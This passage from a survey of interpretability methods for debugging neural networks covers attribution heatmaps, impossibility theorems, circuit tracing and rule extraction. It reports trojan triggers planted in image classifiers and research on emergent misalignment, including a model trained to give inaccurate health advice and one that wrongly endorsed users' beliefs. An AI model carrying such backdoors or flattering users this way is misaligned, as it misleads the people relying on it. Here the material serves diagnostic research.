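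In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to how the follow-up measured success. Heatmaps they made from pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, where perfect heatmaps scored 1. They proposed replacing the human observer with a classifier. For each of three planted shortcuts, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, then trained the classifier to tell from a heatmap which group the network belonged to. On a dataset of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for networks not used in its training, where guessing would give 50%.

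So the heatmaps contain information that people overlook. Even on pictures without the shortcut, the classifier was 84% to 90% accurate if they came from the class that the shortcut normally marked. But it had learned from 140 networks with or without that shortcut, and producing such networks requires already knowing what the shortcut is.

### Trojans and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a network, associations between a specific trigger and a wrong output. In one, a small green star patch on a picture of a wallet made the network classify it as an orangutan. Only one in every 3,000 training pictures carried such a patch, but the star caused this error 98% of the time.

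Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch, and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the patch's location. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using the network. Only occlusion consistently did better than the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better on average, and Integrated Gradients was not among them.

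This was a test of confirmation, and it favored the methods because they received the trigger. The measure is a little strict, because a heatmap that highlighted only the tips of the star would correlate poorly with the whole patch but might still alert a person. But trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary shortcuts may be harder to find.

Six of the 16 methods work by altering the input. Occlusion, for example, covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. Five of these six methods did better than the edge detector on average. Of the ten methods that use gradients, only the plain gradient did.

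Attribution methods can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the developer's pictures, such as a wallet with a green star. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that synthesise features, building a picture or patch from scratch to produce a chosen output. They showed the results to 100 people per method, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly less than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None of the methods worked for triggers that were a visual style, such as the texture of elephant skin.

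These results are weak, but the task is much harder. One of the methods, which searches natural images for patches that fool a network, also found failures that look like ordinary dataset bias. For instance, adding young children to pictures of tandem bicycles could make a classifier label the bicycles as tricycles.

### What the scores can't determine

Better heatmaps or more careful users might fix some of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that they can't fix all of them. The theorem concerns questions about what happens to the output when one feature of the input changes by a limited amount. Whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray is such a question, because it asks if the output would change along with the watermark's pixels. The argument has five premises:

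1. The attribution method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
2. The method is linear. Here this means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
3. The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. A black image is usually far enough away.
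4. The network may be any member of a rich class, which can combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Networks built from ReLUs qualify if they are reasonably large.
5. The developer has only the scores, and wants a rule for reading them that works for every network in the class.

Integrated Gradients is complete and linear, and so is SHAP, another widely used method. Suppose the developer's rule answers "yes" or "no" to whether the output depends on the feature. Its sensitivity is the probability of a correct "yes" and its specificity the probability of a correct "no", each taken for the network on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

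specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "yes" gives 0 + 1 = 1. No way of interpreting the attribution scores guarantees a higher sum.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and ask what happens when the input moves by up to 0.1 in either direction. Take three networks:

- The output of network A climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, and then stays at 1.
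- The output of network B stays at 0 until 0.9, and then climbs to 2 at 1.1.
- The output of network C climbs to 2 at 0.9, and then falls to 0 at 1.1.

A, B and C all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the score is 1 in each case. Yet near the input, A is flat, B rises and C falls. The same construction works with many features if the output depends on only one of them, because linearity then gives that feature the same score as before. Raising a feature with a high score may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it.

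The theorem is about the worst case, and real training might never produce networks like B and C. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested how well attribution methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output responds much to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all cases. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but none did on images. The image result matters less for debugging, because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people look at whole regions of a heatmap.

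Some questions escape the theorem. If the network is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. If the change is small enough, the gradient gives the answer directly, since it measures the response to tiny changes. And a developer can always run the network on changed inputs and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this, in which the developer tries random values within the range and answers "yes" if any of them changes the output by more than a threshold ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the range has size δ, then after n tries

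specificity = 1 and sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark requires roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. In the medal question, "gold" counted both as a word and as a column match, so adding the two scores makes more sense than asking which feature was responsible.

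### What defenders of attribution can reply

One reply is that people should treat a heatmap as a source of hypotheses and test them by ablation, which removes or neutralises part of the input. This seems right, and the theorem doesn't apply to ablation, because ablation runs the network again. Mudrakarta and colleagues worked this way when they deleted high-scoring words and added trigger phrases. The false alarms on the hospital tag are a good reason to insist on ablation, since removing the tag would have shown that the healthy network didn't need it. But ablation can only test a hypothesis that someone has formed, and people in the study with 200 participants had trouble forming one.

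Examining many cases together helps in forming hypotheses. If "many" triggers prev in one question, it could be an oddity, but a list compiled from the whole validation set can show a recurring pattern. Clustering similar heatmaps can reveal such patterns in images. The classifier that Cardozo and colleagues trained suggests that this approach can find more than people notice by eye. Aggregation works best when the parts of the input can be identified consistently across examples, as words can. This is harder with pixels, since one in the top left corner may belong to a tag in one scan but not in the next.

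A poorly chosen baseline also explains some failures. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, because the pixel is the same in the input and the baseline. A network could rely entirely on a black stripe, and the heatmap wouldn't show it. A similar problem affected prev in the medal question, because the network also chose prev on the empty question. Changing the baseline is worth trying, but it won't fix every failure. Bilodeau and colleagues found that setting every feature to its minimum generally worked better than setting it to zero, but that both were often close to random guessing. Their theorem holds for any baseline outside the range in question.

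### Attribution on language models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, which give one answer per picture. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that this makes attribution scores ambiguous. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The developer can choose which tokens may receive credit for "noir", and each choice gives a correct answer to a different question. If every earlier token can receive a score, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive scores, most of the credit goes to "black".

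When an invented fact in a summary gets most of its attribution score from the summary's own earlier words, a developer can't rule out the source document as a cause, because the document may have shaped those words. In an experiment with 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that 29% of the total attribution went to the model's own tokens and 25% to the question.

Nguyen's test model also caused errors in Integrated Gradients because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change between the baseline and the input, and the scores then no longer add up to the change in output. Keeping the choice fixed reduced the error substantially.

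Newer methods try to trace influence through the tokens the model generates. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that its method beat ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons on two datasets with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, by 11% on average. The comparisons measure faithfulness, which is how well the scores identify the tokens that affect the output when altered. Faithfulness is itself difficult to measure, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out a flaw in one common test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, and can appear more faithful for that reason alone.

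Even a faithful attribution method could leave a developer unsure what is wrong. *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that on hate speech Integrated Gradients concentrates on a few toxic keywords and overlooks words that matter in context. This may be a weakness of Integrated Gradients, or it may equally be a correct description of a model that reacts to keywords and ignores context, which would be a failure worth finding. The scores alone can't distinguish these two cases, but a developer could check by putting the same keywords into harmless sentences.

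The recent work on language models therefore makes attribution easier to interpret but does not overturn the results on images. The work most relevant to debugging combines attribution with testing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution scores to choose which words to edit, then checks whether the model's output still behaves as it should. It describes failures such as relying too heavily on names and on words typical of a topic.

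## Following influence along paths inside the network

Mudrakarta also used attribution to extract from Neural Programmer a list of synonyms for column names. If a question mentions a "country" and the table has a column headed "Nationality", the network has to connect the two, and a list of such connections would help anyone writing rules for the same task. For each column the network chose, Mudrakarta took the question words that contributed most to the choice and counted how often they recurred across the validation questions. The list for "Nationality" correctly included "country", but it also included "or", which is not a synonym.

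The odd entry came from questions such as "did Austria or Russia score more points", which contain no synonym for "Nationality". According to Mudrakarta, the network picks the column partly because "or" marks a comparison between two entries, and Austria and Russia are entries in that column. If so, "or" did influence the choice, and its high Integrated Gradients score was correct. But its influence took a different route through the network than the influence of synonyms does, and the score combined all the routes.

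### Splitting a score by route

A path is a chain of operations that leads from one input to the output. By the chain rule, the gradient along a path is the product of the gradients of its steps, and the full gradient is the sum over all paths. For a path p that runs from the input xᵢ through the intermediate results v₁ to vₖ, the gradient is

∂Fᵖ/∂xᵢ = ∂F/∂vₖ × … × ∂v₂/∂v₁ × ∂v₁/∂xᵢ.

Mudrakarta defined path attribution by putting this in place of the full gradient in Integrated Gradients:

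IGᵢᵖ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵖ(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The shares of all the paths from xᵢ add up to the ordinary score IGᵢ(x), because the gradients of the paths add up to the full gradient at every point between baseline and input. By completeness, the shares of all paths from all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). Path attribution therefore divides each input's Integrated Gradients score among the paths that start at that input.

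To find synonyms, Mudrakarta used the hand-made sketch of the network to choose one route. Along this route, the question words feed into a summary of the question, which the network compares with the column names. Other routes pass through the table cells that match the question, or through the operation and column chosen in the previous step. A word can affect the choice along those routes without meaning anything like the column's name. Some of the results were:

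| Column | Top words, all paths | Top words, chosen path only |
|---|---|---|
| nationality | country, or, nationality, each, many, which | country, nationality, which |
| nation | nation, number, many, or, difference, total, how, between, before | nation |
| venue | where, many, how, venue | where, venue |
| points | top, number, many, total, how | top, number, many |
| name | before, or, difference, intersecting, number, after, total, mayor, rex, below | before, or, after, mayor |

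The first three lists are much cleaner. The list for "nationality", for example, no longer includes "or" but keeps "country". The last two improved less, and the list for "name" still includes "or". Mudrakarta judged the lists by eye and acknowledges hand-picking the route. The dissertation's account of the remaining routes also misses one, which is easy to do when grouping paths by hand. In the sketch, the final encoding of the question feeds straight into the choice of column, and this path passes through none of the places the dissertation lists.

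Mudrakarta found firmer evidence in translation networks, using attribution to work out which source word each translated word came from and comparing the results with alignments made by people. These networks had an attention mechanism, which gives the part that writes the translation direct access to particular source words. Leaving out the paths through attention raised the agreement, where 1 would be perfect, from 0.65 to 0.77 for one German-to-English network, from 0.59 to 0.69 for another, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for an English-to-German one. However, the attention weights alone did as well or slightly better for the last two networks. Mudrakarta conjectured that the route through attention carries grammatical patterns, such as a noun following an article, but did not test this.

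### What the share of a path means

A network can approximate an if-statement with a soft switch, which blends two values instead of choosing one:

F = P·A + (1 − P)·B.

The output F equals A when the switch P is 1 and B when P is 0. Let P = x, A = 2 and B = x. As the input x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, F rises from 0 to 2. The input affects F along two paths, one through P and one through B.

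The gradient through the switch is A − B, or 2 − x, which averages 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient through the value is 1 − P, or 1 − x, which averages 0.5. The distance from the baseline is 1, so the switch path receives 1.5 and the value path 0.5. These shares sum to 2, which equals the total change in the output.

The split between the two paths depends on B, even though B doesn't affect the output at x = 1, where the switch points entirely to A. We therefore can't conclude that the switch is responsible for three quarters of the output. Suppose B is 3x instead of x, with the switch and A unchanged. F still rises from 0 to 2, but the switch path now receives 0.5 and the value path 1.5. If B is 5x, the switch path receives −0.5.

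The share changes because moving the switch partway trades some of B for some of A, and the gain depends on how large B is at that point. Mudrakarta noticed more generally that the gradient along one path depends on values that arrive by other paths, and that path attribution cuts this connection. The dissertation leaves open what the resulting number formally means. The number can still help find synonyms, since a developer can check whether "country" is a sensible entry, but a developer shouldn't read it as a measurement of how much a branch mattered.

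### Which paths belong together

A modest network with ten fully connected layers of 100 units has 10²⁰ paths from each input to each output. That is too many to examine individually, so the analyst has to decide which paths' shares of the influence to add together.

In networks that process images, units that share the same weights form a filter, which responds to one pattern wherever it appears. Mudrakarta suggested filters as a natural way to group paths. Most later work concerns transformers, the networks behind large language models, which can be divided up differently. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from and adds to this list. Attention layers move information from one token to another, using several attention heads in parallel. MLP layers process each token separately.

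A network can be treated as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. This graph is small enough for a computer to search. A circuit is a part of the graph that accounts for some behaviour. For example, researchers have looked for the circuit that makes a model continue "the war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32.

Activation patching tests one component at a time. The developer runs the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one, say with 1701 as the first year, then copies an activation from one run into the other and measures how much the output changes. Path patching, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it, confines the change to a chosen path. Both methods give direct evidence of cause and effect, but they are slow. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that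 ACDC, an early program for finding circuits automatically, has to run the model separately for every edge.

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with an estimate. If an edge carries the value e on the original prompt and e* on the corrupted one, and M is a measure of the behaviour, then swapping the values changes M by roughly

(e* − e) · ∂M/∂e.

Edge attribution patching, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scores every edge by multiplying a gradient by a distance from a baseline, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. It then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores. The gradients for all edges come from the same calculation, so the method needs only two forward passes through the network and one backward pass.

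The estimate fails where the gradient is zero, as it did in the one-input example with ReLU. The KL divergence, a popular measure of behaviour, tracks how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids this by using measures designed for each task.

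*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) borrows the remedy from Integrated Gradients and averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. It judges a circuit by its faithfulness, here meaning how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the network. On three tasks, including the one with the years, circuits found with three or more points had similarly high faithfulness, while two points were too few. The method uses five to be safe, which makes it five times slower than the single-gradient version. Sundararajan and colleagues needed at least 20 points to get accurate scores, but here the scores only had to be good enough to pick out the important edges, and they were, despite being inaccurate.

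These methods find the edges that matter for an answer, but they don't explain what the connected nodes do. A developer may learn that an answer depends on the connection from one attention head to another and still not know what is going wrong there.

### Graphs of internal features

Units and attention heads are hard to describe because each one usually does several unrelated jobs. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to separate these jobs. It takes the activations x at some point in the original network and rebuilds them through a large hidden layer h:

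h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vh.

Training adjusts W, b and V to make x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of h at zero. Each entry of h is an internal feature, and the corresponding column of V is the direction in which the feature pushes the activations. To find out what a feature responds to, people read the texts that activate it most.

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain, but not how the network computes them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses a variant called a transcoder, which takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. Replacing the MLP with the transcoder lets a developer follow the influence of one feature on another. This influence splits into a part that depends on the current input and a part that is the same for all inputs.

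In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic went further and trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because they included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

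A replacement that disagrees half the time is a poor guide to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for every prompt. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they freeze the attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head takes information from, at the values they had in the original. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and features influence each other linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

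A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the paths between the two features that don't pass through a third. The resulting attribution graph is thus a form of path attribution in which the features determine the grouping.

Freezing the attention patterns also removes the ambiguity in the soft switch example. If P stays at 1, the output is A, and B gets no credit however large it is. But the graph then doesn't show why the switch pointed to A. Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when they gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question, with three options, about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the correct answer, option B, to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

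### What the graphs have revealed

In an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59, two main groups of paths have a fairly clear meaning: one works out the last digit from 6 and 9, and the other estimates the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. It kept the tens digit and apparently added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the explanation is incomplete.

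Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a case closer to the medal question. Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have done this by first identifying Texas or by recalling a similar sentence, and the graph suggested it did some of both. To test the first route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento.

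Getting from the raw graph to such an account takes a lot of work. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and people then merge related features by hand. In a prompt about an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but only the letter D mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none that covered all their cases. Mudrakarta left open the problem of how to group paths. The problem now is how to group features, which is easier for people but still has to be done by hand.

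Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. The share may well be lower for the inputs that matter most in debugging, because developers expect many failures on unusual inputs, and transcoders reconstruct those badly. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they couldn't trace the refusal back to the text.

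The graphs also omit features that should have been active but weren't. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and other features suppress them when the model recognises a name. If it wrongly recognises a name and invents an answer, it does so partly because the features for declining are inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictitious person, Michael Batkin.

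Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular language models with public weights, so others can now apply the method to their own models.

### Comparing misaligned and acceptable answers

A method from OpenAI also uses comparison, but it looks for the features behind a type of bad answer instead of mapping everything that happened on one prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, first applied it to a model that had been further trained to give inaccurate health information. The model also misbehaved on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

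OpenAI had earlier used a sparse autoencoder to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o. Its researchers compared the model before and after the additional training, then tested the features whose activity had changed most. This method requires both versions of the model, and a feature can change a lot without causing the bad behaviour.

Latent attribution requires only the faulty model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected prompts that sometimes led to an acceptable answer and sometimes to a misaligned one. For each feature, they then estimated how much its activity on the prompt raised the probability of the answer that followed. At one token of the prompt, the score of a feature with direction d is

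δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a stands for the activations at that token, ā for their average over many prompts, and g for the gradient of the loss on the answer. The loss is lower for more probable answers, so the score is high if the feature is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more probable. Testing the features directly would mean a separate run for each, and the autoencoders typically have two million.

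Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the tokens, subtract the acceptable answer's average from the misaligned answer's, and then average the differences over all the pairs. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The averaging is an advantage over pixel heatmaps because the same feature recurs in different prompts.

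Using only 35 pairs of answers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing found that many of the hundred highest-scoring features had directions close to words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral". To check whether these features affected the behaviour, they strengthened or suppressed each one while a model wrote new answers, and had GPT-5 grade the results. They compared these features with a hundred chosen by change in activity. More of the highest-scoring features could make answers more or less misaligned, and their average effect was larger. The same was true when they used 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

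The same feature ranked first in both cases. In ordinary text, it was most active on heated political arguments. Strengthening it in separate, well-behaved models raised misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. This surprising link between two seemingly unrelated faults doesn't prove that the feature caused the original bad answers, because strongly promoting inflammatory language could make almost any model misbehave. Suppressing features in the faulty model provides better evidence, and suppressing many of the hundred did reduce its misaligned answers.

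The formula has the same weakness as attribution patching. It assumes that the gradient stays about the same between the actual and the average activation. Where it doesn't, Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend Integrated Gradients or another refinement.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose two units in a network compute the same thing, and the output is the larger of their values. Deleting either unit leaves the output unchanged, so each one alone is a circuit that reproduces the network perfectly. A search for the smallest faithful circuit will return one of the two, perhaps depending on which edge it tested first. If the shared computation is faulty and the developer disables the returned unit, the other will keep producing the same wrong answers.

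The choice of tool can also change the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is Denmark. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If this also happens in the original model, the shorter graph omits part of the model's computation.

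Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large language model, so researchers have turned to tiny networks whose mechanism they do know. In a preliminary note, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A transcoder trained on random lists recovered these units almost perfectly. Olah then replaced 5% of the training examples with copies of a single list, which had ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder then learned a feature specifically for this list. The original layer processes the list like any other, but the transcoder's training favours keeping few features active, so it uses one special feature instead of three general ones. A developer relying on this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network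 had memorised an example. The transcoder may also give wrong outputs on unfamiliar lists that the original layer handles correctly.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from 2026, demonstrates a distortion that is more serious for debugging. Its toy network computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all sixteen possible inputs without activating any feature at the second layer. Its first-layer features wrote the final result directly, like entries in a lookup table. But the second layer is essential, because the real network stops working if its one unit is removed.

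Training again favours the wrong explanation, because letting an active feature write to further layers adds little to the training loss, whereas activating another feature at a later layer adds more. A computation with several steps can therefore look like a memorised shortcut, and developers should be suspicious of graphs in which an intermediate step is missing. The Dallas example is less doubtful, because the graph showed the step through Texas and changing that step changed the answer.

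Real language models show signs of the same distortion. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer showed no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect because the true circuits are unknown.

### How far testing helps

Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. When they deleted one feature and measured the effect on another, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. They also made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. A developer can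 therefore trust a short stretch of a graph more than a long chain.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once and report the layer where the effect is largest. Lindsey and colleagues add that their way of making the change guarantees some of the predicted effects. They treat the effect on the model's actual output as the most important evidence, which is a sensible rule for debugging too. Even if a circuit passes that test, a second circuit may have the same function. The developer can look for one by disabling the first and checking whether the fault returns.

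Better training could prevent some of the errors. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and that of the original layer. The Jacobian is the table of gradients of every output with respect to every input, so two mechanisms that give the same output can still have different Jacobians. The penalty removed the feature for the repeated list, but some neighbouring features were still slightly wrong. It is unclear how well this would work in a language model. Olah expects a language model's Jacobian to also contain side effects of storing many features in the same units, which a transcoder shouldn't copy.

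Even a faithful set of features may not be the best tool. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on criticisms of interpretability research, cites results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models, where sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines. Latent attribution might close that gap by choosing better features, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared their chosen features only with other features from an autoencoder. A useful control that takes little compute would be to steer with the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and acceptable answers, without using an autoencoder.

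## Extracting rules that describe what the network does

An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. To learn how a network behaves in general, a developer would have to study many graphs and work out what they have in common. Rule extraction aims for the general description from the start, by producing explicit statements that imitate the network. A typical extracted rule looks like this:

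IF x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ ≤ 0.3 THEN class A.

Here x₁ and x₂ are parts of the input, and the conditions between IF and THEN form the rule's premise. A rule set may contain thousands of rules. If several apply to the same input but have different conclusions, a vote can decide between them. Extracted descriptions can also take other forms, such as decision trees, automata or grammars.

### Fidelity is not correctness

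Four measures show how useful a rule set is:

- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network.
- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rules give the right answer.
- Coverage is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. On the rest, the rule set gives a default answer or none.
- Size is the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

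The size of the extracted rules is a proxy for their readability, which is harder to measure. In the Darmstadt master's thesis *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Zilke acknowledges good objections to equating short rules with readable ones, but uses size because it is simple and most earlier work used it.

Suppose a rule set gives the same answer as the network on 90 of 100 inputs and the right answer on 70. On the 90 inputs where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. At most 10 of the rules' 70 right answers can fall outside those 90, so both are right on 60 to 70 inputs and both are wrong on 20 to 30. These shared errors are useful for debugging, because rules that matched the network only where it was right would not describe its failures.

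A fidelity of 90% is also less impressive than it sounds if the network gives the same output for 85 of the 100 inputs. Always guessing that output would already achieve a fidelity of 85%. The rules match the network on only five more inputs than that, and they may still explain very little about the 15 inputs that the network treats differently.

### Querying the network

Some extraction methods, called pedagogical, treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. Others, called decompositional, translate the network layer by layer using its internal activations. The simplest black-box method trains a decision tree on the training inputs to predict the network's outputs instead of the correct answers. Each split in the tree tests one part of the input against a threshold, and each path from the top to the bottom is a rule.

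A more careful strategy is to choose inputs one at a time. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used this strategy on recurrent networks that read a string of characters and then accept or reject it. They extracted a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each character moves the automaton to another state or leaves it in the same state, and the final state determines whether it accepts the string.

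One method uses L\*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987, to build an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network on one string and records whether the network accepts it. An equivalence query submits a complete automaton and returns either approval or a counterexample, which is a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.

One of the languages Weiss and colleagues tested consists of all strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row. For a network that has learned it, the extraction could go as follows:

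1. The network accepts the empty string, "0" and "1". L\* has no reason yet to tell these apart, so it proposes an automaton with a single state that accepts everything.
2. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "000", which the network rejects.
3. L\* compares what happens when strings continue. Adding "00" to the empty string gives a string that the network accepts, but adding it to "0" gives "000". The empty string and "0" must therefore lead to different states. In the same way, adding a single "0" separates "0" from "00".
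4. The final automaton has four states. Three of them record whether the string currently ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. The fourth means that three 0s have occurred in a row, and it rejects whatever follows.

Membership queries are easy, but no program can answer an equivalence query by trying every string. Weiss and colleagues look inside the network for this step, so their method is only partly black-box. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, the state vector, and updates it after every character. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of possible state vectors into regions and treat each region as one state, which gives a second, cruder automaton. A program follows both automata through the same strings. Where they conflict, at least one must differ from the network, so the program runs the network to find out which. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the program returns the string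 as a counterexample. If the cruder one is wrong, the program splits a region in two and starts again.

This method works well for small languages. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it took at most 30 seconds to recover the exact language the network was meant to learn.

A harder test used strings of letters and parentheses, which the network had to accept only if the parentheses balanced. No finite automaton can do this for every depth of nesting, because it would have to count without limit. With each counterexample, L\* produced an automaton that handled one more level. Within 400 seconds, the automaton handled eight levels and agreed with one of the networks on 99.98% of its training strings. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples by trying random strings instead, the automaton reached only two levels and 87.12% agreement. The network had made no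 mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings, but one of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that it accepted.

Rule extraction can help with debugging even when it fails to produce a useful automaton. A network that recognised simple email addresses had classified all of its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Of the seven counterexamples the search generated, three were mistakes by the network and four were mistakes by the proposed automaton. A developer needs to know what an email address looks like to tell which are the network's mistakes. Random search found no counterexamples in 400 seconds. The last automaton L\* proposed had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from reading it.

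### Translating the layers

Black-box methods can miss patterns that are simple for the network. Zilke gives the example of testing whether one number is at least as large as another. A single unit can do this exactly by subtracting the two. A decision tree that compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold has to approximate the boundary with a staircase, and in the worst case needs a separate step for every training example.

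Zilke's DeepRED therefore extracts rules from the layers, starting at the output. Its predecessor CRED, which handles a single hidden layer, shows the principle. Take a network with hidden units h₁ and h₂ and inputs i₀ and i₁. A first decision tree predicts the network's output from the hidden units and yields the rule

IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1.

Further trees then predict, from the inputs, when each of these conditions holds. Suppose that h₂ > 0.5 holds if i₀ > 0.5, and also if i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ has the value a or b. Suppose also that h₁ ≤ 0.6 holds if i₀ ≤ 0.4. Substituting these descriptions into the rule gives

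IF i₀ ≤ 0.4 AND i₁ = a THEN class 1,
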